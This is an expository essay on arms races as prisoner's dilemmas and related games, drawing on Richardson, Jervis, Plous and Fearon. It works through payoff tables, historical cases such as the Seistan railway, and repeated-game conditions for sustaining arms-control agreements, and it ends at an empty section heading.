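# The Prisoner's Dilemma in Great-Power Arms Competition, and When Negotiated Restraint Becomes Feasible

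## The arms race as a prisoner's dilemma

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, defines arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that prompt them to compete in acquiring military capability. Britain and Germany competed in building battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union had a much longer race with nuclear weapons. The term dates from the nineteenth century and is a little misleading, because an arms race has no finish line.

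Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies, a wider idea than disarmament. The economist Thomas Schelling did much to separate the two. In an essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) urged readers to look past disarmament to anything rivals might do together to make war less likely or less violent. A treaty that leaves every missile in place but makes a surprise attack harder would count. Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the field its three standard aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which the Stimson Center restates as avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the scope and violence of a war if one comes. These aims can conflict. For instance, a small force is cheap but may be easier to destroy in a first strike.

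The prisoner's dilemma is the standard explanation for why two governments often fail to call off an arms buildup, even when it costs both of them money and makes neither safer.

### The game

Take two states, A and B. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to arm or to restrain. (Game theorists usually say "defect" and "cooperate".) Each of the four possible outcomes gives each state a payoff, a number that stands for everything the state cares about in that outcome, such as its safety, its budget and its influence over the other. Four letters cover the possibilities. A state gets T if it alone arms, R if both restrain, P if both arm, and S if it alone restrains. In a prisoner's dilemma T is the best of these, then R, then P, then S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and with A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

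| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the top left cell, neither state builds, so both keep their money and neither gains on the other. In the bottom left, only A builds. It can then press its demands on the weaker B, and its payoff of 5 is the value of that advantage minus the cost of the weapons. The top right reverses the roles. In the bottom right, both build and the buildups cancel out. Each state is roughly as secure as before, but has paid for weapons that would make any war more destructive.

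If B restrains, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by restraining. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraining. Arming is therefore A's best reply to either choice (a "dominant strategy"), and since the table is symmetric, it is B's as well. Both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining.

That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes each player's strategy in equilibrium as a best response to the other's. Mutual arming qualifies because a state that switched to restraint by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint does not, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by arming. The two outcomes in which only one state arms are not equilibria either, since the other state would do better by arming too. Mutual arming is therefore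 the game's only equilibrium, and it is also the only outcome that both states would exchange for another.

Trust does not prevent this outcome. Suppose the two leaders meet beforehand and each promises to restrain. If A believes B's promise, A arms because arming yields 5 and restraint yields 3. If A doubts the promise, A still arms, because arming yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the game gives states both offensive and defensive incentives to arm. Fear of being the only one unarmed would be enough to make a cautious state arm, while a confident state would arm for the chance to be the only one armed. Jervis concludes that arming is the only rational response when the game is played once.

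Whether an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the two governments rank the possible outcomes. According to an essay on disarmament from E-International Relations, each must want to have more weapons than the other, dread having fewer, and still prefer that both have few rather than many. If one of these preferences changes, the game may become a stag hunt or a deadlock, for example, with quite different prospects for a deal. In a single play, any four payoffs in the same order give the same result, but their sizes start to matter once the game repeats.

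### Where the game came from

In January 1950, a few months before the game got its name, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation had two people play it a hundred times in a row for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) gives the details. One player stood to earn more than the other, but each player's four outcomes had the ranking just described. Equilibrium play in every round would have earned the first player nothing and the second 50 cents, while mutual restraint in every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. The pair whose play Flood reported in detail took home 40 cents and 65 cents, a good deal more than the theory predicted but less than they would have earned through mutual restraint.

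Dresher and Flood had deliberately chosen a hard case for equilibrium theory, and they read the result as evidence against it. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the usual theory. John Nash, the mathematician who had devised the equilibrium concept, disagreed with their reading. He wrote to them that the players were playing "one large multimove game", in which each could respond to the other's earlier moves, rather than a hundred separate games. Strictly, arming in every round was still the only equilibrium, because the players knew which round was the last. Neither player has a reason to show restraint in round 100, so neither has a reason to show it in round 99 to protect cooperation in round 100, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Nash thought a hundred rounds were too many for people to reason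 through in that way. Dresher and Flood printed his comment and kept their own interpretation.

The mathematician Albert Tucker saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up the story of the prisoners to go with it. Rasmusen (2005) traces the story to "A Two-Person Dilemma", unpublished notes that Tucker handed out at Stanford in May 1950. In the version in EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold two suspects separately and try to get each to implicate the other. Confessing, which corresponds to arming, leaves each suspect better off whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do.

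The prisoners' story does not mention weapons, but it was easy to apply to the superpowers. RAND did much of its work for the US Air Force, and by the 1950s Washington and Moscow looked much like two players who could not trust each other's promises and had no court to enforce them. Rasmusen and Roth cover the game's origins, and *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) gives a short history of its later use in political science. Fearon writes that the prisoner's dilemma became a common model of the US–Soviet race, and that the repeated version became a model of arms control, in which steady mutual restraint represents a treaty that both sides keep.

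### Richardson's equations

An older model had no players in this sense at all. Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist, best known for the mathematics of weather, who began writing down equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Let x be the level of arms of one country and y that of the other. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

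dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first country builds arms faster the more arms the second country has (the term ky, where k measures how strongly the first country reacts). It builds more slowly the more arms it already has (the term −ax), because of the burden of paying for them, which Richardson called fatigue. Grievances that do not depend on either country's arsenal add a constant g to its rate of building. The second line describes the second country in the same way.

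The race settles into a stable balance if ab > kl, which Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. If the second country adds one unit of arms, the level at which the first would settle rises by k/a, which in turn raises the second country's settling level by kl/ab. The disturbance dies away if kl/ab is less than one, which is the same condition. With a = b = 2, k = l = 1 and g = h = 10, both countries settle at 10 units, and a shock shrinks to a quarter of its size with each round. If k and l are 3 instead, the shock more than doubles each round.

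When both arsenals are zero, the equations reduce to their grievance terms, dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, so the countries start to rearm at once if the grievances remain.

Faria and Martynyuk add a time lag τ, to allow for intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and the building of factories. Even when ab > kl, the balance now holds only if τ is below a threshold. Writing D for ab − kl, the threshold is

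π/(4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)]

For the stable example above, the threshold is about 0.52, or roughly six months if the rates are yearly. With a longer lag, each country responds to a situation that has already passed, and arms levels swing more and more widely around the balance. An earlier analysis had put the threshold three times too high. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it, but the equations can't support so strong a claim. They describe arms levels, not decisions to go to war, and Smith points out that a runaway solution could just as well end in bankruptcy.

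Richardson did not think that people were bound to behave like this. His equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The prisoner's dilemma is bleaker in that both governments have stopped to think, understand the position perfectly, and arm anyway. But it also offers more hope, because governments that make choices can choose differently if the consequences change. An agreement is one way to change the consequences, though Richardson's model includes no decision-makers who could reach one.

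The evidence for either model is thin. Richardson fitted the equations to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons, or because both sides are worried about a third country. Smith finds only limited statistical evidence for stable equations of this type. Some of the better evidence comes from India and Pakistan, which showed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. That pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. According to Smith, game theorists have mostly not tried to test their model against data, and have used historical examples to illustrate the mathematics.

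### A railway to Seistan

Officials do sometimes rank outcomes in the way the game assumes, and Jervis found a case in the British archives. On 20 March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British cabinet on strategy, about whether to extend the Indian railway from Quetta to Seistan, a region on the border between Persia and Afghanistan where Russia might build a line of its own. If only one country built, it would gain a considerable advantage at considerable cost, defensive for Britain or offensive for Russia. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be "no better off than we are at present". Nicholson thought this was still much better than letting Russia build alone, so he favoured the railway.

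These three cases are T, S and P. Jervis remarks that leaving out the fourth, in which neither side builds, strongly biased the analysis.

Nicholson's wording partly fills the gap. Neither power had a railway to Seistan "at present". If building on both sides would leave Britain no better off than that and a good deal poorer, then R is better than P, as the game requires. The memorandum does not establish whether T is better than R, because Nicholson never weighed the considerable advantage of building alone against the considerable expense. If the advantage was worth the money, Britain should have built whatever Russia did; otherwise, it should have built only if it expected Russia to, and the sensible course was to find out whether Russia would. Nicholson's argument shows that Britain should have built a railway if Russia built one, which is half of what the recommendation needed. The memorandum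 also has little on how Russia would have ranked the four outcomes, and the game requires both powers' rankings.

The missing case, a ban on building railways, already had a precedent. In 1890 Persia promised Russia that for ten years it would neither build a railway on its territory nor allow anyone else to. The text of the agreement is in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 3939/1926 Pt 5 'Revision of Aitchison's Treaties'*. According to Hansard (1902), Lord Cranborne told the House of Commons a year before Nicholson wrote that the government had reason to believe there was an agreement of this kind to postpone railways in Persia, and that Britain was not a party to it.

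Thirteen months later, another soldier came closer to the full problem. Kitchener (1904), in *Persia*, signed a paper on the defence of India that proposed a different line, from the sea to Seistan, and a different rule for building it. In the passage that survives in the Qatar Digital Library's *Persia* file, Britain would start work as soon as there were signs that Russia had started. This might even lead the Russians to give up their own expensive scheme. Kitchener expected that Britain would probably have to build the line eventually, so he was not proposing permanent restraint. But his rule made British building depend on Russian building, which Nicholson's three cases did not allow for.

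Meanwhile, work had begun on the first stretch from Quetta. Hansard (1903) records a railway under construction as far as Nushki that July. Progress was slow after that. Papers in the Qatar Digital Library's *Quetta-Seistan Railway* show that ministers were still asking in 1916 whether an extension was a "cogent military necessity".

### What a single play leaves out

The two-by-two table cannot represent Kitchener's rule, because both states choose at the same moment and only once, so neither can wait for signs of what the other is doing. Real rivals choose again with each annual budget, and a government that arms today has to consider what its rival will do next. Nash raised this objection to the experiment at RAND. It is the most important objection, because the case for arming in a single play does not automatically carry over to a game with no known last round.

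Repetition helps only if each side can see what the other has done. Flood and Dresher's players learned each other's choice after every round. A government can observe a rival's railway across a desert almost as easily, but the rival can hide a weapons laboratory for years. The government may then respond to a violation long after it began, or accuse the rival of one that never happened.

The game also ignores the fact that weapons last. The table covers a single play, and the usual repeated version has the same four payoffs in every round, regardless of what each state has already built. Fearon objects that real arsenals accumulate, so building this year changes what building next year can achieve, and that states can also attack, which neither version of the game includes. A state that has fallen far enough behind may not get another round in which to retaliate.

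Finally, in the table, "restrain" is a single choice with a single payoff. In practice there are many ways to restrain, and they suit the two sides differently. The ministers of 1916 were asking whether it would be enough to take the line only as far as Dalbandin, an option between building to Seistan and leaving things as they were. Two rivals who both prefer some limit to none can still fail to agree on which limit.

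## Whether rival powers really have these preferences

In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments rank the outcomes T, R, P, S. If a government swaps any two neighbours in that list, it is playing a different game. Putting R above T, because it would rather have mutual restraint than a lead, gives the stag hunt. Putting P above R, because it prefers a mutual buildup to mutual restraint, gives deadlock. Putting S above P, because it would sooner fall behind than go through a mutual buildup, gives chicken. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, the equilibria when both sides share a ranking are as follows:

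| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Both arm |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Both restrain, or both arm |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | One arms and the other restrains |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Both arm |

An observer who sees two rivals building weapons therefore can't tell from that alone which game they are in.

### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

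The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag, and all will eat well if each keeps his place. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a small meal and lets the stag escape. Let R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. State A now does best to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) and to arm if B arms (1 against 0). If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 1 + p from arming, so A restrains if p is above one half.

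Talks can help here, because each side would willingly keep a bargain that it trusted the other to keep. But a promise alone is weak evidence of a state's intentions. A state that secretly plans to arm also wants its rival to show restraint, since that gives it a payoff of 2 rather than 1, so it would make the same promise. Jervis adds that governments can't bind their successors, so even a rival that sincerely wants the status quo today may not want it in ten years.

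In chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A state with these preferences gives way if it is sure that its rival will arm, so each tries to look unable to give way. Talks then tend to become a contest of threats. Mutual restraint is still better for both than a mutual buildup, but a side that can credibly threaten to wreck it may extract concessions. Jervis gives the example of de Gaulle, who won them from his partners by threatening to break up the Common Market.

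Oye points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that in Deadlock, where at least one side prefers a mutual buildup to mutual restraint, no coordination of policy can benefit both. The two sides may still hold talks for the sake of appearances, as critics have alleged of the disarmament talks of 1955. Oye also cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts turn to the more interesting games too quickly. When they see conflict, they should first ask whether the two sides had any common interest.

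Some American analysts think the present arms competition is a deadlock. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that America's rivals arm in pursuit of hostile political goals and use arms control to gain advantages over the United States. If so, agreements would be harder to reach and to trust, but the competition could still be a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player wants an advantage because T is its first choice. In a deadlock, the rival would also prefer an arms race to any limit that bound both sides. A government that first asks for lopsided terms may still settle for equal ones.

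### What changes the payoffs

In Jervis's account, circumstances and policy can change the four payoffs. Restraint becomes more likely if R or S rises, if T or P falls, or if each side becomes more confident that the other will restrain itself.

Jervis thinks that fear of S, the payoff from restraining alone, is the main cause of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. Suppose that in the stag hunt S is −8 rather than 0, because a surprise attack could destroy the state. The state likes mutual restraint as much as before, but it now needs to be 90 per cent sure of its rival before it will restrain, rather than 50 per cent. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. Austria had strong powers on its borders and might not survive the wait, so it claimed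 a right to interfere in its neighbours' revolutions.

The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was largely about S, the payoff from showing restraint while the rival arms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

A state can also raise its rival's S. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened sites, because a rival that doesn't fear a first strike has less reason to arm in a hurry. However, the state then loses some of its power to coerce that rival.

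T, the payoff from arming while the rival holds back, depends on what a state can gain from a lead in weapons. The gain may be small if the weapons can't take territory, or if the territory would be expensive to hold. A lead may also hurt the state later. After 1871 Bismarck wanted the other powers' help in keeping Europe as it was, and found it harder to get because they mistrusted him after his earlier wars.

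Lowering P is less straightforward. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), new technology makes arming more expensive, so that a state loses a further 1.5 whenever it arms. T falls to 3.5 and P to −0.5, while R and S do not change. The ranking is now T > R > S > P, which makes the game chicken. Each side has a stronger reason to avoid a mutual buildup, but also a stronger reason to try to frighten the other into restraining alone. Jervis thinks the best position is one in which a state would lose little if its rival cheated but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down altogether.

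### Offence, defence and Jervis's four worlds

The payoffs also depend on the kinds of weapons available. Jervis says that the offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This depends partly on the relative cost of attack and defence. Suppose that 50 cents spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack. If A adds a billion dollars' worth of forces, B can restore its security for 500 million, A can answer that with 250 million, and total spending levels off at about two billion. This is like the stable case in Richardson's equations, with a military reason for the weak reactions. It also depends on timing. If striking first brings a large advantage, two governments may go to war in a crisis even though neither wanted to.

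In the table, an advantage for the defence lowers T, because a state with a lead can conquer less, and raises S, because a state that has fallen behind can still hold out. If T falls from 5 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the stag hunt described above. If S also rises from 0 to 0.5, a state needs to see only a one-in-three chance that its rival will show restraint before it does the same. P probably rises too, since two rows of fortresses are less likely to start a war than two forces built to strike first. A higher P makes an arms race less frightening and so weakens the reason to negotiate.

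It also matters whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a government can protect itself without threatening anyone, so it has an option besides arming and restraint. R rises, since two states can agree to give up offensive weapons and keep their forts. S rises as well, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which gives its neighbours some warning. Other states can also learn something about a state's aims from what it buys.

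It is hard to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks this goes too far. Forts and fixed guns can't advance into another country, and Russia's broad railway gauge hindered armies crossing the border in either direction. But even a fort can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected Central European countries to rethink their policies once German fortifications prevented France from coming to their aid. In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel.

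Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Missiles that can only retaliate against cities help preserve the status quo, whereas a system that protected a country's own cities might let it attack without fear of retaliation. Land-based missiles can be used for either retaliation or attack, because they can also destroy other land-based missiles. Submarine-launched missiles are poor weapons against other submarines, so one side can build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Jervis admits that this argument is much weaker if leaders see the number of warheads as a sign of resolve, or think they could fight a limited nuclear war.

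Putting the two variables together gives four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | World 1: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Arms races are likely. | World 2: the security dilemma remains but is milder, and rivals' security needs may be compatible. |
| **They look different** | World 3: states can arm without threatening others and get warning of attack, but aggression may still pay. | World 4: peaceful states can be safe without alarming anyone, and conquest is hard. |

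Jervis thinks the second world comes closest to most of history, but Europe before 1914 is harder to place. He says it resembled the first world, since leaders who remembered Bismarck's quick victories expected the attacker to win. But trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defender, and he also says the fourth world would have existed in the first decade of the century if leaders had understood their technology. Elsewhere in the same article, he says it was impossible to tell offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period from 1871 to 1914, which would point to the second world. The years before 1914 suggest that the payoffs leaders believe in matter more than the actual ones. Leaders may be wrong about their own payoffs, and they know even less about their rival's.

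### Asking the two sides

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) drew on a survey of the US Senate, a survey of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and a review of public declarations by the US and Soviet governments. He concluded that each superpower's first choice was for both to disarm, but that each believed the other's first choice was to be the only one armed. He called this a "perceptual dilemma" and thought it described the nuclear arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma did.

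Suppose states A and B both have stag hunt payoffs, with 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for a lead, but each thinks the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A then expects B to arm whatever happens, so A arms and gets 1 rather than 0. B reasons in the same way. Each sees the other arming, as it predicted, and has no reason to revise its opinion. Unlike the players in an ordinary stag hunt, who can also both end up armed, each state in this perceptual dilemma is wrong about which outcome the other likes best.

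This is a plausible account of the Cold War, but the evidence for the preferences is weak. The Soviet answers came from stand-ins, who could report only what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. Public declarations are weaker evidence still, because a government that hoped for a lead would have good reason to say it wanted mutual disarmament. Jervis recommends that states play down the gains from exploiting a rival and emphasize the gains from cooperation. Senators answering a survey may have had similar reasons to give the respectable answer. Their answers about what the Soviets wanted are perhaps more informative, although a senator in the 1980s could also lose votes by sounding too trusting of Moscow.

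Other evidence supports the claim about misperception. At the Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one is pursuing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the alliance was proof of Soviet aggression. Opinions later shifted, and by the mid-1970s, according to figures Jervis cites, 36 per cent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been arguing over whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

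Australian members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners were less inclined to see a misunderstanding. They more often thought the two superpowers were in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual dilemma, and many saw both as aggressive. They had less reason than a senator to portray Washington favourably, but they had no special knowledge of what either government wanted.

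The University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) surveyed the American and Russian publics for *Americans and Russians on Nuclear Weapons and Disarmament* (2007). According to the Program for Public Consultation's *American and Russian Publics Strongly Support Steps to Reduce and Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, large majorities in both countries favoured sharp cuts, and complete elimination once advanced methods of international verification were in place. These answers suggest that both publics ranked R above P, which counts against deadlock. They don't settle whether both also ranked R above T, as in a stag hunt, or below it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The verification condition fits either game, since S is the worst outcome in both. The respondents were also citizens in 2007, whereas Plous was interested in Cold War policymakers.

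If Plous is right, a government has more to gain from restraining first. A state that restrains alone in a single prisoner's dilemma loses, but in a perceptual dilemma its restraint might correct the rival's mistake. Plous (1987) tested this in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* by having people play one game or the other. Keeping to the status quo sustained competitive behaviour, attitudes and emotions in both games. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiment helps to show how people would behave if they had these preferences, but it can't show that governments have them.

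Misjudging a rival's preferences can also do great harm. Jervis thinks that British leaders in the 1930s, believing that the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, were too ready to see Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo.

### Whether rivals match each other's spending

Researchers can study states' preferences through their budgets, without asking anyone. The usual test fits a version of Richardson's equation to yearly military spending. The coefficient on the rival's spending the year before is an estimate of k, which measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's spending.

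How a state should be expected to react to a rival's arming depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, a state arms whatever its rival does, so the weight on the rival's arming should be close to zero. In a stag hunt it should be positive, because each side copies what it expects from the other. In chicken it should be negative, because a state backs down when it is sure that the other will arm. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can also give a positive weight, if each side punishes the other's buildup with one of its own. These predictions are rough, because a real budget is an amount rather than a yes or no, and a government that would arm regardless may still arm more heavily against a bigger rival.

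The action-reaction pattern that Smith reports for India and Pakistan therefore fits a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma better than a deadlock. But the two countries also fought each other in 1965 and 1971, and a war can raise both military budgets even if neither government is responding to the other's spending. The pattern broke down around the time both countries acquired nuclear weapons, possibly because, as Jervis's account of nuclear deterrence suggests, a country that is sure it can retaliate doesn't have to respond to every new weapon on the other side.

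The US–Soviet race is harder to test, because Moscow kept its true military budget secret and researchers had to work from outside estimates. A good fit in one period also doesn't guarantee a good fit in another. Jervis isn't surprised that Richardson's equations fit the years before 1914, when governments believed that the offence had the advantage and reacted sharply to each other's budgets. His theory implies that the equations should fit less well when the defence is strong.

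The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes the common claim that American nuclear programmes set off a spiral of action and reaction. Its study is advocacy rather than a statistical test. Even if it is right, a rival that builds at the same pace whatever Washington does may still want a deal. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player also defects whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to that result.

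A government may also fail to react to a rival because its reasons for arming are domestic. Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, described how bureaucratic, economic and military constituencies form behind each new weapon. On this view, last year's budget should predict this year's quite well, and the rival's budget should add little to the prediction. Domestic interests can also change the payoffs. Suppose that contracts, jobs and careers are worth an extra 2.5 to a government whenever it arms. In the original prisoner's dilemma, T rises to 7.5 and P to 3.5, while R stays at 3. The government now prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, and the two countries are in deadlock even though neither has hostile aims. A concession from abroad would do little to end it, but finding other work for the arms factories might. Jervis notes that domestic pressure can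 also discourage arming, because urgent needs at home make arms more costly to a government and so weaken the security dilemma.

Military budgets don't easily reveal why a state reacts to a rival's spending as it does. A state might raise its spending when its rival does because of fear, deliberate retaliation or a shared crisis, and it might react only weakly because of domestic politics, ambition or confidence in its defences.

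### Which treaty "restrain" stands for

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) thinks researchers were asking the wrong question when they tried to find which two-by-two game best fitted a case. To answer it, they had to decide how each state ranked the four outcomes, without guidance from the theory. They spent most of their effort arguing about preferences and about what counted as arming or restraint. Fearon suspects this was so difficult because the games are bad models of what leaders face.

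Earlier writers had sorted international problems into types. Arthur Stein, for instance, saw the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as addressing something like a prisoner's dilemma, and agreements on radio and air traffic as addressing a coordination problem. Fearon replies that almost every attempt at cooperation involves both kinds of problem, one after the other. The parties first have to bargain over which treaty to write, and then they have to enforce it, when each may be tempted to cheat.

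The objection is serious because the ranking of R and P can depend on which treaty "restrain" refers to. Suppose an arms race gives each side a payoff of 1, an equal ceiling gives each side 3, and a freeze that preserves A's lead gives A 4 and B 0.5. Both sides prefer the equal ceiling to a race, but B prefers a race to the freeze, so the game looks like a deadlock if "restrain" means the freeze. An observer who saw B reject the freeze might conclude that B had no interest in arms control when it was only holding out for better terms, which makes Wagner's advice to suspect deadlock first risky. Governments also hide how little they would accept, so hard bargaining and a true deadlock can look the same from outside for years.

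The surveys have the same problem, because mutual disarmament is only one of many possible agreements. A senator who ranked it first might still have voted against a missile ceiling that seemed to favour Moscow.

Preferences still matter under Fearon's argument, but researchers should ask about them one treaty at a time. Both sides must prefer a particular treaty to an arms race, or they won't sign it. Deadlock also remains possible, in the strict sense that no possible treaty would leave both sides better off. Fearon himself models the enforcement stage as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do best to arm while the other kept to the terms.

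## How repeated play can sustain restraint

A government that breaks an agreement this year faces the same rival next year, when the rival may arm too. Whether that prospect deters cheating depends on how much the government cares about next year. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 today if it comes next year and 2.43 if it comes the year after. A payoff of 3 every year forever, starting now, adds up to 3/(1 − δ), or 30.

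### Grim triggers and tit-for-tat

Suppose that both states restrain until one of them arms, and that from then on both arm for ever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

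With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. A state that gives next year at least half the weight of this year has no reason to cheat, as long as it expects its rival to follow the rule. The threat is credible because once both sides are arming, neither can gain by stopping alone.

Tit-for-tat is a milder rule: restrain in the first period, then copy whatever the other side did in the period before. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, which each superpower might leave alone for fear of losing its own. Against tit-for-tat, a state can cheat for ever, which pays only if δ is below the threshold just given. It can also cheat once and then make amends. In that case it gets T now and S next period, when it restrains and its rival retaliates, instead of R in both. This doesn't pay if T + δS is no more than R + δR, or

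δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

Here that is 2/3. The cheater has to be more patient than before, because the punishment lasts only one period.

Punishing a violation can also leave the punisher worse off. Suppose B cheats once and both sides then follow tit-for-tat strictly. In the next period A arms while B restrains, then B arms while A restrains, and they keep alternating. A averages about 2.5 a period, but would get 3 by ignoring the first violation. Whenever δ is above 2/3, A would rather overlook a violation than punish it, so B has some reason to doubt the threat.

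### Uncertain endings and too many equilibria

None of these threats works if both sides know which period is the last, because restraint then unravels backwards from the end, as in theory it should have done in the hundred rounds at RAND. If nobody knows when the game will end, the unravelling has nowhere to begin. Let q be the probability that there will be another period. A payoff that may never arrive is worth less, so q lowers the value of the future just as impatience does, and δ can stand for the two multiplied together. With perfectly patient players and q = 3/4, the game lasts only four periods on average, yet restraint is an equilibrium. In a game of exactly a hundred periods it isn't. (A treaty's expiry date need not count as a last period, provided that the two sides expect to go on dealing with each other afterwards.)

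Restraint is only one of many equilibria in the repeated game, and arming in every period remains another. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each side more than the payoff it could guarantee itself, which here is P. For instance, both sides could show restraint in two years of every three, with A alone arming in the third. A would average 3.67 and B 2. B would resent this arrangement but prefer it to an arms race, so the threat of one could hold B to it.

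Even the choice between a grim trigger and constant arming is partly a matter of expectations. With δ = 3/4, the totals over the whole game are:

| | B follows a grim trigger | B always arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows a grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always arms** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. A does better to follow the trigger strategy if A thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that B is following it too. The required chance falls to about 6 per cent at δ = 0.9 and rises to 100 per cent at δ = 1/2. Two patient rivals who would both gain from mutual restraint can therefore still arm, because each expects the other to arm.

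### How long a violation can go unanswered

So far a cheater has enjoyed its advantage for exactly one period. Fearon lets time run continuously instead, and supposes that the other side responds after a detection lag, Δ, which covers both noticing the violation and doing something about it. Let r be the yearly discount rate, so that at r = 0.1 a payoff loses about a tenth of its value for each year of waiting. A cheater gets T until the lag is over and P from then on. Under a grim trigger, restraint holds if

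rΔ ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]

This is the earlier condition with e^(−rΔ) in place of δ. With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69, so at r = 0.1 the agreement can hold with a lag of up to about 6.9 years. A government that expected to lose office soon might discount at 0.3, which would reduce the maximum lag to 2.3 years.

The gain from cheating matters even more. Suppose a weapon would give its sole owner great power over the other side, so that T = 21 and S = −20. S must fall too, because otherwise the two sides could do better by taking turns arming than by both showing restraint. At r = 0.1, the tolerable lag falls to about one year.

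Fearon also finds that, between equally powerful states, an equal agreement is easier to enforce than a lopsided one. A lopsided treaty holds only if the side that gets less is willing to keep it. If a treaty gives A 4 a year and B only 2, with T and P as before, A would comply even if it could get away with cheating for nearly 14 years, but B would cheat if it could get away with it for more than about 2.9 years.

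Governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect they couldn't enforce. Fearon concludes that serious talks tend to happen where monitoring and enforcement are manageable, and that other obstacles, such as disputes over terms, then look like the main difficulty. Someone who studies only existing treaties may therefore underestimate the problem of cheating for weapons that no treaty covers.

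The formula assumes that the other side eventually finds out and can still retaliate when it does. It would not apply to a secret lead large enough to decide a war.

### Tournaments and mistakes

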